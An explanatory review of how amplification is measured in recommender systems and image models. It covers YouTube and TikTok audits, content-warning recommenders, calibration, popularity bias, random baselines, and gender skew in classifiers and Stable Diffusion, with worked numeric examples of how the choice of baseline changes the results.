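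The researchers did this for 125 people, 93 of whom had substantial far-right content in their first 60 videos. Such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample, so a random selection would have contained almost none. They repeated the experiment up to three times per person because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts.

| Rule | Estimated gap | In standard deviations of video scores |
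|---|---|---|
| Top of the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three gaps are positive, so following recommendations led to less partisan viewing. The estimates are intercepts from a regression that also includes what people watched in the first half, so they are not simple averages. Each additional far-right video in the first half increased the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. For centrist viewers, the bots and the control ended up with similar videos. Further tests gave similar results for far-left viewers and for the 17 heaviest far-right viewers when their bots also subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

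A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a viewer loses interest in far-right videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar about 30 videos after the switch. The homepage changed more slowly and still contained a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took even longer to adapt, but the sidebar did not.

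### What the bot comparison assumes

Hosseinmardi and colleagues wanted to know what people would watch without recommendations. The control bot does not quite show this, because it replays choices a person made while YouTube was showing them recommendations. Suppose the viewer with a score of 0.20 would have scored only 0.10 without recommendations, but often clicked on the most partisan video in the sidebar. The bot that always takes the top video still gets 0.12. The experiment would imply that recommendations lowered this person's score by 0.08, although they had raised it by 0.10.

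The design therefore gives a good answer to the narrower question of whether people would see more or less partisan videos if they let YouTube choose everything. It can't rule out that recommendations help people find extreme videos that they then select. The recommender may also have shaped the first 60 videos.

The experiment also assumes that YouTube treats the bots like the people they imitate. The bots ran in early 2023 on histories from 2021 and 2022, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The histories came only from desktop computers. All videos from a channel got the same score, and about a fifth of videos had no score and were left out of the main analysis. An average score can also hide a few very extreme videos among many moderate ones, so it helps to also have Haroon's counts of problematic channels.

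These differences in design explain how a sock-puppet study can find amplification where a counterfactual-bot study finds moderation. Haroon and colleagues compared very-right puppets mainly with centre puppets, and any recommender that personalises will show the two groups different videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared a bot with a far-right viewer who kept choosing far-right videos. The earlier table of homepage recommendations shows both results. The very-right share is 172% higher than for centre puppets, but 35% lower than it would have been if the puppets had kept watching as they began.

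The headline of the Annenberg School for Communication's press release for the bot study, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, goes further than the evidence. Bots have no opinions to change, so they can show which videos people would see but not how the videos would affect them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* comes closer to testing how the videos affect people. Its participants chose up to five videos in a session on an imitation of YouTube, where the recommendations were either balanced or mostly from the same side as the last video. The effects on attitudes were limited, but a single session cannot rule out effects that build up over months.

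### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) describes a simulation in which recommendations can lead to extreme videos, yet few people reach them that way. The simulation has 600 users and 600 items, and the items are divided into five topics from far left to far right. Each item has a utility for each user, meaning how much that user values it. Far-left and far-right items have high utility for a few users and almost none for the rest.

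The recommender has no information about politics. For each user, it finds the ten others with the most similar histories and recommends items they have consumed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first let all the users interact with it to generate training data. They then restarted individual users with a single item in their history and followed them for 20 steps.

In one simulation, the restarted users picked at random from the 20 recommendations, much as an audit bot does. They saw more and more far-left and far-right items wherever they started. For those who began with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17%. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so by the end they were recommended about 36% more often than they would have been in a random selection. This is probably because fans of a niche topic all consume the same few items. A user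 who picks one of those items by accident soon resembles the fans, and the recommender then suggests more of them.

In the other simulation, users chose each item with a probability proportional to its utility. Suppose a centrist sees three far-right items and 17 others, and values each far-right item a tenth as much as each of the others. The chance of picking a far-right item is 0.3/17.3, or less than 2%, compared with 15% for a random pick. Centrists rarely chose a first far-right item, so their choices rarely led the recommender to suggest more.

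The baseline in this simulation is what users would consume if they could choose from the whole catalogue according to their preferences:

relative utility of a topic = total utility of its items for the user / total utility of all items for the user

Suppose a far-right user assigns a utility of 4 to each of the 75 far-right items, 3 to each of the 125 right-wing items, 1 to each of the 200 centrist items, and 0 to the rest. Far-right items then account for 300 of the 875 units of total utility, a relative utility of 34%. If they make up 25% of what this user consumes with the recommender, the amplification relative to that baseline is −27%. In the simulation, users never chose extreme items more often than the baseline predicted, whichever topic they started with. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that users who want more of this content than the recommender offers will look for it through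 subscriptions and other websites, which fits what Chen and colleagues observed.

The model shows that a recommender can favour extreme items when users follow it blindly, yet reduce consumption of those items when users follow their own preferences. It doesn't show that YouTube works this way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an existence proof, and they tested only one set of parameters. They also gave users fixed tastes, so the recommender cannot radicalise anybody. The baseline is much easier to calculate in a simulation than on a real platform, where researchers would have to estimate how much each person values millions of videos.

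### Audits since 2025

The most recent of the main YouTube experiments described here dates from early 2023, and results this old may no longer apply. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies of TikTok after more than three years and found significant changes. One of the earlier studies had found that following an account influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, how long a puppet watched a video mattered most, and following somebody through TikTok's website did not seem to work at all. The results also depended heavily on the choice of metric and on small details of the puppets' behaviour.

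Puppets may be hard to train. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to give 25 accounts a meaningfully political feed, so the researchers made the accounts search for political content too. If training fails unnoticed, an audit will find little personalisation, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the platform amplifies nothing. Haroon's puppets only watched videos, but their very different homepages show that YouTube responded to what they watched.

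A large audit of TikTok used yet another baseline, this one based on popularity. Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, ran 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia, which watched about 394,000 videos. To check whether Republican videos were simply more popular, they predicted in the published version, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, what the accounts would have seen if recommendations had depended only on figures such as views, likes and followers. They then compared the Republican share minus the Democratic share in the predicted and actual feeds. If the predicted difference is 4 percentage points and the actual one is 10, popularity leaves 6 points unexplained.

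The Republican skew remained after this adjustment and came mainly from videos attacking the other side. But views and followers partly result from earlier recommendations, so the adjustment may hide part of the effect.

Newer studies of YouTube leave gaps. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) covers the platform's short videos, which the earlier experiments did not examine separately. It measures how far chains of recommendations move from the topic and emotional tone of the starting video, not whether they become more extreme. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (November 2026) is more recent, but its bots ran during the 2022 French presidential campaign. They started from YouTube's news section without cookies and followed four automatic recommendations, so YouTube had almost no viewing history to respond to.

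These studies can't establish how many extreme videos YouTube recommends in late 2026. The figures from 2019 and 2020 are out of date, and those from 2023 are at best a rough guide to desktop viewing today. Haroon and colleagues also built a website to publish the recommendations that left-wing, moderate and right-wing puppets receive each day. Continuous measurement against the same baseline would show when YouTube's recommendations change.

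## Sensitive content in film and fan fiction recommendations

Outsiders cannot run YouTube's or TikTok's recommender, but anyone can train a recommender on public ratings and compare its output with several baselines. Kovacs and colleagues did this for content that many people want to avoid, such as gore or sexual abuse. They found that personalised recommenders amplified it less than random or popularity lists did. This result may be partly due to how they averaged over users.

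### Ratings joined to content warnings

Kovacs and colleagues built two datasets. The first combines film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site, with votes from Does the Dog Die?, where visitors say whether a film contains any of 137 things, from the death of a dog to domestic violence. A film carries a warning if at least 75% of the votes are yes. This dataset has 32,604 films and about 23 million ratings. The second covers 306,111 stories from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, and 46 million "kudos", the site's version of a like. Its 36 warnings come from tags that the site's users added.

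The researchers trained recommenders on the ratings and kudos alone, without the warnings. Their personalised systems use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts how well the two match. For comparison, they ran a random recommender, which picks works the user has not yet rated or liked, and a popularity list. They then calculated

Amplification@k = (share of the top k recommendations with a warning) / (share of the user's history with that warning) − 1

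The researchers looked at the top 100 recommendations (k = 100) for each of 1,000 random users from each dataset. If 12% of a user's recommendations contain gore, compared with 8% of the user's history, amplification is +50%. The researchers calculated amplification for every warning and averaged the results for each user. In the film data, a user's history was the top quarter of their ratings, so the baseline leaves out films they disliked. In the fan fiction data, it was every story they had given kudos.

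| | Highest amplification | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Popularity list | Random | Personalised |
| Fan fiction | Random | Popularity list | Personalised |

Both personalised systems generally recommended fewer works with warnings than the users' histories contained. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that personalised algorithms do not amplify warnings compared with the other lists, though they call the analysis preliminary.

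### Why the average favours personalisation

Suppose a warning applies to 2% of user A's history and 18% of user B's, an average of 10%. A random recommender shows both users 10%. The ratio of the recommended share to the history share is 5 for A and 0.56 for B, which average 2.78. The study would report amplification of +178%, although the average share is 10% in both the histories and the recommendations.

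This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages. If a recommender shows everyone the same share r, the ratio for a user whose history has share h is r/h. The function 1/h is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

average(1/h) ≥ 1/average(h)

Multiplying both sides by r gives

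average(r/h) ≥ r/average(h)

When r equals the average history, the right-hand side is 1, so the average ratio is above 1 unless all users have the same history. For two users with shares m − d and m + d, the average ratio is m²/(m² − d²). In the example, m is 10 and d is 8, which gives 100/36, or 2.78. If the histories were 6% and 14%, the average ratio would be 1.19, even though the recommender would be doing the same thing.

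A personalised recommender gets a lower figure because its lists follow users' histories. All the recommenders in this table show sensitive content equally often.

| Recommender | Shown to A (history 2%) | Shown to B (history 18%) | Average exposure | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% | 10% | +178% |
| Partly personalised | 6% | 14% | 10% | +89% |
| Matches each history | 2% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
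| Exaggerates each history | 1% | 19% | 10% | −22% |

The last row matters most for the study's conclusion. A recommender that shows people more of what they already watch most, and less of everything else, gets a negative figure even though total exposure is unchanged. The low figures for the personalised systems therefore don't prove that they showed people less sensitive content. They may have, but checking this would require averaging the shares before dividing, or averaging the differences in percentage points. Either calculation gives zero for every row.

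Those averages would also hide the fact that the random recommender shows user A five times as much sensitive content as A's history contains. Anyone worried about people who usually avoid such content should look at users like A separately.

The comparison between the random and popularity lists is more reliable, at least for a single warning. The popularity list is nearly the same for every user, and random lists differ but have about the same expected share of works with the warning. The average ratio for each recommender is therefore roughly its share of such works multiplied by the same average of 1/h, so the recommender with the larger share gets the higher ratio. For pornography in fan fiction, the popularity list had a slightly higher ratio than the random one. This makes sense because stories with that warning had about 35 more kudos on average than stories without it.

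### Users with nothing in their history

The ratio is undefined for a user whose history contains no work with the warning. Kovacs and colleagues solve this by adding to the history one invented work that has the warning. The result then depends on how many works the user has rated or liked.

| Works in history | Baseline with the invented item | Amplification if 1 of 100 recommendations has the warning | Amplification if 5 of 100 do |
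|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | −79% | +5% |
| 35 | 2.8% | −64% | +80% |
| 200 | 0.5% | +101% | +905% |

In every case, a user who had never chosen such content starts to see it. Under the metric, this can count as a 79% reduction or a tenfold increase.

The problem affects many warnings. The average fan fiction user had given kudos to about 35 stories, so adding an invented item sets the baseline at 2.8%, but 20 of the 36 warnings apply to a smaller share of the whole catalogue. For example, only 0.4% of stories have a warning for racism. If a user with 35 stories has read none with this warning, a random list will usually seem to reduce it.

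The invented item therefore tends to lower the figures for rare warnings, while differences between users raise them for the random and popularity lists. Which effect is larger depends on how many users needed an invented item. It would be clearer to leave these users out of the ratio and report the share of their recommendations with the warning.

### The popularity list and the accuracy of the recommenders

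Kovacs and colleagues attribute the popularity list's high figure for films to many warnings being associated with higher popularity. But in their own table, seven of the ten most common film warnings are associated with lower average ratings, including kidnapping and blood or gore (both 0.15 stars lower). Only alcohol abuse, hospital scenes and sad endings are associated with higher ratings. The explanation could still hold for the other 127 warnings, but it fails for blood or gore, which the popularity list amplified more than the other two recommenders did.

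The two findings can both be true. A list of 100 films depends on the very top of the ratings, where gory films could be common even if their average rating is low. Missing votes may also contribute. Nobody had voted on about 79% of the pairs of a film and a warning. The rating comparison uses only films with clear votes, but a film without votes counts as having no warning when it appears in a recommendation list. A list of films that attract many votes will therefore seem to contain more sensitive content than a random list, which includes many films that nobody has labelled.

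"Popularity" is also a misleading name for the film list, because the researchers sorted films by average rating. A film that three people loved can rank above one that a million people liked. The accuracy tests suggest that this happened. The researchers hid a tenth of each user's ratings and checked whether the recommenders found the films that the user liked. With 100 recommendations per user, the popularity list found two such films per thousand users, while random lists found four. A list of widely seen films would almost certainly have done better. In the fan fiction data, where popularity meant the number of kudos, the popularity list found 67 hidden stories per thousand users and the random one found five.

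The personalised fan fiction recommender also found only five, no more than random selection. It did better than random in the first ten places. The researchers also ran this test on a tenth of the stories, but measured amplification with a model trained on all of them. Still, the fan fiction result may describe a system that had learned little about what its users like. The personalised film recommender found more, with 22 hidden films per thousand users. Neither result supports a general claim about personalisation, since a commercial recommender that predicts people's choices well might treat sensitive content differently.

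### Calibration

Earlier work also compared recommendations with the user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A calibrated list would contain about 70% romance and 30% action. In the terms used here, both genres would have 0% amplification relative to the user's history.

Recommenders optimized only for accuracy tend to miss this target. Suppose a system's only data on this user is the 70/30 split between romance and action, and it has to predict the genre of the next film. Always predicting romance would be right 70% of the time. Predicting romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The most accurate list is therefore all romance, which amplifies romance by 43% and removes action. Real systems have more data than this, but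 Steck found the same tendency in MovieLens data. Among the tenth of users with the least calibrated lists, documentaries made up about 3% of what people had watched and almost none of what the system recommended.

The same process could explain low figures for sensitive content. If a warning applies to only a few of the films a user likes, an accurate recommender may drop those films because they are a minor interest, whatever they contain. For a user who mostly watches horror, it may instead favor films with such warnings.

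Steck measures how far a list is from the history with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

miscalibration = sum over all genres of p · log(p/q)

Here p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the recommendations. A perfectly calibrated list scores 0. For the romance fan, a list with 80% romance scores 0.028 and one with 60% scores 0.021, so exaggerating the main interest scores slightly worse than understating it. Because a genre missing from the list would make the result infinite, Steck mixes 1% of the history into the recommendations before calculating. With this correction, the all-romance list scores about 1.13.

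Unlike Amplification@k, this measure can handle a genre that is missing from the history, since p is then 0 and the genre adds nothing to the sum. But the measure therefore reflects new sensitive content only through the content that the new material displaces. It also combines all genres into one number that is never negative, so it doesn't show which genres the system amplified.

Steck then re-ranked the recommendations to reduce miscalibration. A moderate setting lowered the average miscalibration score for the top ten films from 0.677 to 0.274, while recall, the share of hidden films that the list contained, fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. A setting that strongly favoured calibration lowered the score to 0.054 but cut recall to 0.090.

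A perfectly calibrated list is not always a good one. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) point out that old preferences may no longer matter, and that someone who has watched only one kind of film will get more of the same. Steck suggests mixing the user's history with a general distribution, such as the average over all users, so that lists also include genres the user has not tried. Little is known about how people respond to calibrated lists. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found only five papers that involved human participants, and almost all the research uses film data.

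A user's history is an especially doubtful target for sensitive content. People can give a film five stars despite a scene of sexual assault that they did not expect and would rather have missed. Their history then records the scene as something they liked, and a recommendation list that matches that history gets 0% amplification. Asking users what they want, as the study of divisive posts did with Twitter users, would distinguish wanting the film from wanting the scene. Kovacs and colleagues argue that users should be able to avoid such content, but their metric does not measure whether users succeed.

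### Averaging over groups before dividing

Earlier researchers avoided part of the problem with averaged ratios by combining users first. In *Crank up the volume*, Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) counted all the films that a group of users had rated and calculated the share that belonged to a genre. They did the same for all the films recommended to the group, and defined

bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of ratings) / share of ratings

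For the two invented users with histories of 2% and 18%, this measure gives 0% for the random recommender if both have rated the same number of films. If A has rated 300 films and B 100, then 6 of A's films and 18 of B's carry the warning, so the combined share is 24/400, or 6%. But because both users get lists of the same length, even a recommender that matches each history perfectly will show them 10% on average, and the measure will be +67%. Weighting each user equally in the history as well would correct this.

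Lin and colleagues compared action and romance films in an older MovieLens dataset with 981 men and 278 women. Action made up 72% of the men's ratings and 50% of the women's. Recommenders that rely on similar users or similar films amplified action for both groups. The women had no preference between the genres, but the men outnumbered them and so had more influence on the recommendations. Two matrix factorisation methods instead amplified romance for the men, moving their recommendations towards an even split.

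Those two methods were also the least accurate of the eight tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.20 and 0.17 for ranking accuracy, while a simple popularity list scored 0.48 and the best method scored 0.62. As with the fan fiction recommender, a system may seem to moderate people's preferences because it has failed to learn them.

Ten of the men had rated no romance films, so Lin and colleagues analyzed them separately instead of assuming a rating history for them. Some recommenders gave these men only action films, while the two least accurate methods gave them a more even mix.

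In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues asked whether recommenders push people towards popular films. They defined a film's popularity as the share of users who had rated it. For each group of users, they averaged the popularity of the films in each person's history, then averaged those results across the group. They did the same for the recommendations and calculated the relative change from the first average to the second.

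This method avoids both of the problems above because it averages before dividing and gives each person equal weight. Most of the recommenders amplified popularity, and the most-popular list amplified it most. The random recommender had a negative figure because a random film is less popular than the films people usually watch. Users' own histories would therefore seem to amplify popularity if they were compared with a random list.

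The figures were highest for "niche" users, the fifth of users whose histories contained the smallest share of popular films. A small denominator explains only part of this. Suppose the average popularity of a recommendation list is 30%, while the average is 10% for niche users' histories and 20% for blockbuster fans' histories. The list amplifies popularity by 200% for niche users and 50% for blockbuster fans, and the difference in percentage points is also larger for niche users (20 compared with 10). Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*, tested nine recommenders on books and also found that most failed to match the tastes of users who read less popular titles.

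### Random selection from which pool?

A random list seems to be the simplest baseline, but the result depends on which items the researcher draws from. Kovacs and colleagues drew from the whole catalogue. On a large platform, a researcher might instead shuffle only the few hundred candidates that reach the ranking stage.

Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Random Isn't Always Fair*, show how much this can matter with an example of ten users and ten producers, A to J. The system picks four candidates for each user, ranks them by relevance and shows the user only the top one. Each producer ranks first for exactly one user, but J is also a candidate for the other nine, usually in last place. If the system shuffles the candidates instead, J has a one in four chance of being shown to each user and gets 2.5 views on average.

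| Producer | Views when ranked | Views when candidates are shuffled | Views when drawn from all ten producers | Amplification over shuffled candidates | Amplification over all producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| D to I | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | +33% | 0% |
| J | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −60% | 0% |

Bower and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, say this can happen in practice when a platform has too few candidates for a user and fills the gap with popular items that aren't very relevant. In a larger simulation, they made ten of 1,000 items much more likely to become candidates. When they shuffled the candidates, the most-viewed 1% of items got more than 20% of all views, a higher share than when they ranked the candidates by relevance.

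Shuffling the candidates is useful for measuring the effect of ranking alone, and drawing from the whole catalogue is useful for measuring the combined effect of choosing candidates and ranking them. If J posted violent videos, the −60% would show that ranking kept most of them from being shown, but not that the system as a whole had made them rarer than they are in the catalogue.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app using both a candidate pool and popularity lists. Park used logs from January to June 2026 to measure the share of clicks that went to articles in the user's personalised list that day, not the share of some kind of content. Of 11,440 clicks on days when the user had a logged list, 11.29% were on articles in that list.

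This number needs a baseline, because even a random list would contain some of the articles people click. For each day, Park pooled the articles from everyone's lists and calculated the chance that a random list of the same length would contain the clicked article. That chance is 10% if the list has 20 articles and the pool has 200, and zero if the clicked article is not in the pool. Other baselines used the articles that appeared most often in other users' lists that day, or those that got the most clicks the day before.

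| Baseline | Expected share of clicks in the list | Actual share relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random list from the day's pool | 9.13% | +24% |
| Articles most often in other users' lists | 9.52% | +19% |
| Most-clicked articles of the previous day | 8.85% | +28% |

The personalised lists matched people's clicks better than any of these baselines, but only by about two percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference from the random list was 0.64 to 4.37 points. The top five places contained 4.99% of clicked articles, compared with 3.41% expected from the pool, so the relative advantage was larger near the top (+46%).

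Drawing the random lists from everything the app published would have given a much higher figure. Suppose an app publishes 1,000 articles a day, each user's list has 20 articles, and a pool of 200 articles appear in at least one list. Suppose also that people click only on articles in the pool. If 12% of clicks are on articles in the user's own list, that is 20% more than the 10% expected from a random list drawn from the pool, and 500% more than the 2% expected from one drawn from all 1,000 articles. The 500% figure mostly reflects which articles the system considered for anyone, while the 20% figure reflects how well it matched articles to individual users.

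Park's pool is even narrower than a usual set of candidates because it contains only articles that appeared in a final list. If the app had put twice as many crime stories in everyone's list, the pool would also contain more of them, and the comparison would not detect the change. The logs also do not record whether a list appeared before or after a click on the same day, and 65% of all clicks came through headline sections of the app. Park therefore treats the results as a measure of how many clicks can be matched to the lists and does not claim that the lists caused them.

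## Gender and occupation in image models

Researchers who say an image model amplifies gender stereotypes usually compare its output with its training images or with official figures on who does which job. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared the output of classifiers, which label existing photographs, with their training images. Most later studies test generators, which create images from a written prompt.

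### A classifier more skewed than its training data

Zhao and colleagues trained one model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, and another to identify objects and the gender of the people pictured with them. For each of 212 activities, they calculated

bias score for women = images of women doing it / images of women or men doing it

In "Men Also Like Shopping" (Zhao et al., 2017), women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions for new photographs, an amplification of 18 percentage points, or 27%. Its abstract instead gives the gap between women's and men's shares, which grew from 33% to 68%, so the same result looks like a doubling.

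To get one number for the whole model, the researchers took the gender with more than half of the training images for each activity and averaged the changes in its score:

mean amplification = (1 / number of activities) · Σ (predicted score − training score)

The result was about 4 points for both activities and objects. Some individual changes were much larger. For example, men were 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training data but 12% in the predictions.

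A classifier can become more skewed than its training data because it has to guess when a photograph is unclear. If two thirds of the cooks in the data are women, "woman" is the best guess for a blurred figure at a stove, so a model that always makes the best guess will label more than two thirds of cooks as women. Zhao and colleagues reduced this effect by keeping the model's gender ratio for each activity within 5 percentage points of the ratio in the training data. This cut mean amplification by 40% for activities and 47% for objects, and accuracy hardly changed.

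### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the object predictions and found problems with the metric. First, it treats an object as male whenever men appear in more than half of its images. Men were in 71% of all the images but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The model strengthened this association by predicting men in about 46% of oven images. The metric counted that as a 10-point reduction in bias because it had classified ovens as male.

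The metric also doesn't show which prediction is wrong. A model that finds too many women among cooks may be mistaking cooking men for women, or it may be failing to notice that men are cooking. Wang and Russakovsky measure these errors separately. In their terms, gender is the group and cooking is the task:

directional amplification = (1 / (number of groups × number of tasks)) · Σ [y · Δ + (1 − y) · (−Δ)]

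Here y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(group and task) > P(group) · P(task). Otherwise it is 0, and the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so that a further fall in an already rare combination also counts as amplification. Δ has two versions:

Δ (group to task) = P(predicted task | group) − P(task | group)

Δ (task to group) = P(predicted group | task) − P(group | task)

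Zhao and colleagues' formula uses predictions for both, P(predicted group | predicted task), which is why it can't separate the two directions.

For keyboards, the original metric showed the share of men rising from 70% to 83%. The separate calculations show that the model detected keyboards too rarely in images of men (in 0.20% of images instead of 0.32%). But when an image did contain a keyboard, the model labelled the person a man 78% of the time instead of 70%. The error therefore came from predicting gender, so fixing the keyboard detector would not have corrected it.

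The model also predicted men too often overall, in 75.6% of images instead of 71.2%. Since 87% of the objects appeared more often with men than with women, this alone raised the average amplification. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff for predicting "man" so that the overall share of men was correct, mean amplification on the original metric fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the ratio constraints had only reduced it to 0.021. So the average came more from one badly chosen cutoff than from stereotypes about particular objects.

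*DPA* (2024) shows with simulated data that the directional metric is always zero if the training data are balanced, however skewed the predictions are. Suppose women are half of all people and half of the cooks in the training data, and the model labels 80% of cooks as women. Neither group is associated with cooking in the training data, so y is 0 for both, and the 30-point rise for women cancels the 30-point fall for men. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that a score of zero on unbalanced data means only that the model has added nothing to the bias in its data, not that its predictions are unbiased.

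### Matching captions to prompts

A classifier that labelled every photograph correctly would not amplify anything, because its predictions would have the same gender ratios as the true labels. An image generator has no correct answer to match, because a prompt for "an engineer" doesn't describe a particular person. Researchers therefore have to decide which training images to compare the generated images with.

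Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much depends on that decision. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and drew 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. They then used a classifier to label the gender of each person and calculated

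amplification = |women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average for all occupations was 12.57 points. The researchers left out occupations whose skew changed direction, since the formula would give zero for a shift from 70% women to 30% women.

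But more than half of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The under-represented gender therefore makes up a larger share of the examples whose captions state gender, and including those examples makes the training data look more balanced than the examples that resemble the prompts. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated gender, but only 10% of the other engineers and 10% of those in the generated images.

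Other differences were unrelated to gender words. For example, "president" in a caption often referred to the head of a company or a sports team, while the model drew heads of state.

The researchers tried two ways of matching the training images to the prompts. One dropped every caption that stated gender. The other converted captions and prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

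| Training images used as the baseline | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions without stated gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest captions without stated gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two thirds of the average amplification disappears with both methods. For the first prompt, the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero. For "A portrait photo of", half of the amplification remains, so the mismatch doesn't explain all of it. The wording of the prompt can even reverse the skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

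Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. When a caption stated the person's gender, the model followed it 98% of the time, so the gender ratios were almost certain to match. Captions that didn't state gender are a better test of what the model adds, and for those amplification was 2.05 points.

### One model, three baselines

Suppose 1,000 training images have captions that include the same occupation. For 400 of them, the caption also gives the person's gender, and half of these images show women. The other 600 captions don't give gender, and 20% of those images show women. Women therefore appear in 320 of the 1,000 images, or 32%. When prompts don't specify gender, a model trained on these images generates women 20% of the time. Women make up 15% of the people in the occupation.

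| Baseline | Women in baseline | Women in output | Difference | Amplification of women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 captions | 32% | 20% | −12 points | −37.5% |
| The 600 captions without gender | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Workforce | 15% | 20% | +5 points | +33% |

The first comparison shows that users see fewer women than the training collection contains. The second shows that the model does not exaggerate the pattern in the examples most like the prompt. The comparison with the workforce combines the effects of the data, the prompts and the model. Women's share of the training images is 17 points higher than their share of the workforce. Leaving gender out of the prompt reduces that difference by 12 points and the model adds nothing, which leaves the 5 points in the table.

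The baseline also affects what a developer should do. Retraining this model to follow its data more closely would change nothing. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. In the example, removing gender words from all 1,000 captions could bring the output closer to 32%.

### Labour statistics as the baseline

Wang and Russakovsky had already used a language model that fills in missing words to show how much the choice of baseline can change a result. They measured which pronouns the model linked to various occupations. A sentence such as "The [blank] went on a walk" has no correct completion, so they had to choose a baseline (people's own completions would be another option). The table gives the amplification from occupation to pronoun for the same outputs under each baseline.

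| Baseline | Directional amplification |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
| Equal use of "he", "she" and "they" | +0.091 |
| How often each occupation and pronoun occur together in Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

The model favoured "he" overall, which increased the skew for some occupations and reduced it for others. The negative total therefore doesn't show that the model was fair.

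The best-known comparison of an image generator with labour statistics is in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022). They generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared them with American figures for 2021. Their classifier labelled all the generated flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers as female, although only a slight majority of real flight attendants were women. It labelled 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones. A larger share of real cooks than of real chefs is white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and tended to draw chefs as white.

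Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) object in *How I Met Your Bias* that such a comparison can't show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or only copied it. This is correct, and the distinction matters for deciding whether to change the data or the model. But the comparison is just as useful to someone worried about what people learn about the world from the images.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with American workforce figures for 2023 in 20 occupations. Women held about 50% of these jobs on average, but they appeared in 23% of the images from version 1.5, 19% from SDXL and 30% from the newest model, SD 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown call the difference from the workforce an "amplification gap", although it often runs against the stereotype. For example, women are 92% of hair stylists but were only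 31% of those SDXL drew. By the formula that Seshadri and colleagues used, the skew shrank by 23 points, from 42 to 19, and changed direction. The models generally overrepresented men, which made men's jobs look more male and women's jobs less female.

Bianchi and colleagues found only women in images of nurses, while Gupta and Brown found 35% men in images from version 1.5, the next release of the same model. Women are about 87% of American nurses, so the images exaggerate the skew by 13 points in the first study and understate it by 22 in the second. The studies used different prompts and gender classifiers, and either could explain the disagreement. One researcher in the later study checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the classifier on 48, but that sample is too small to rule out frequent errors for a single occupation.

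### Which job, and in which country?

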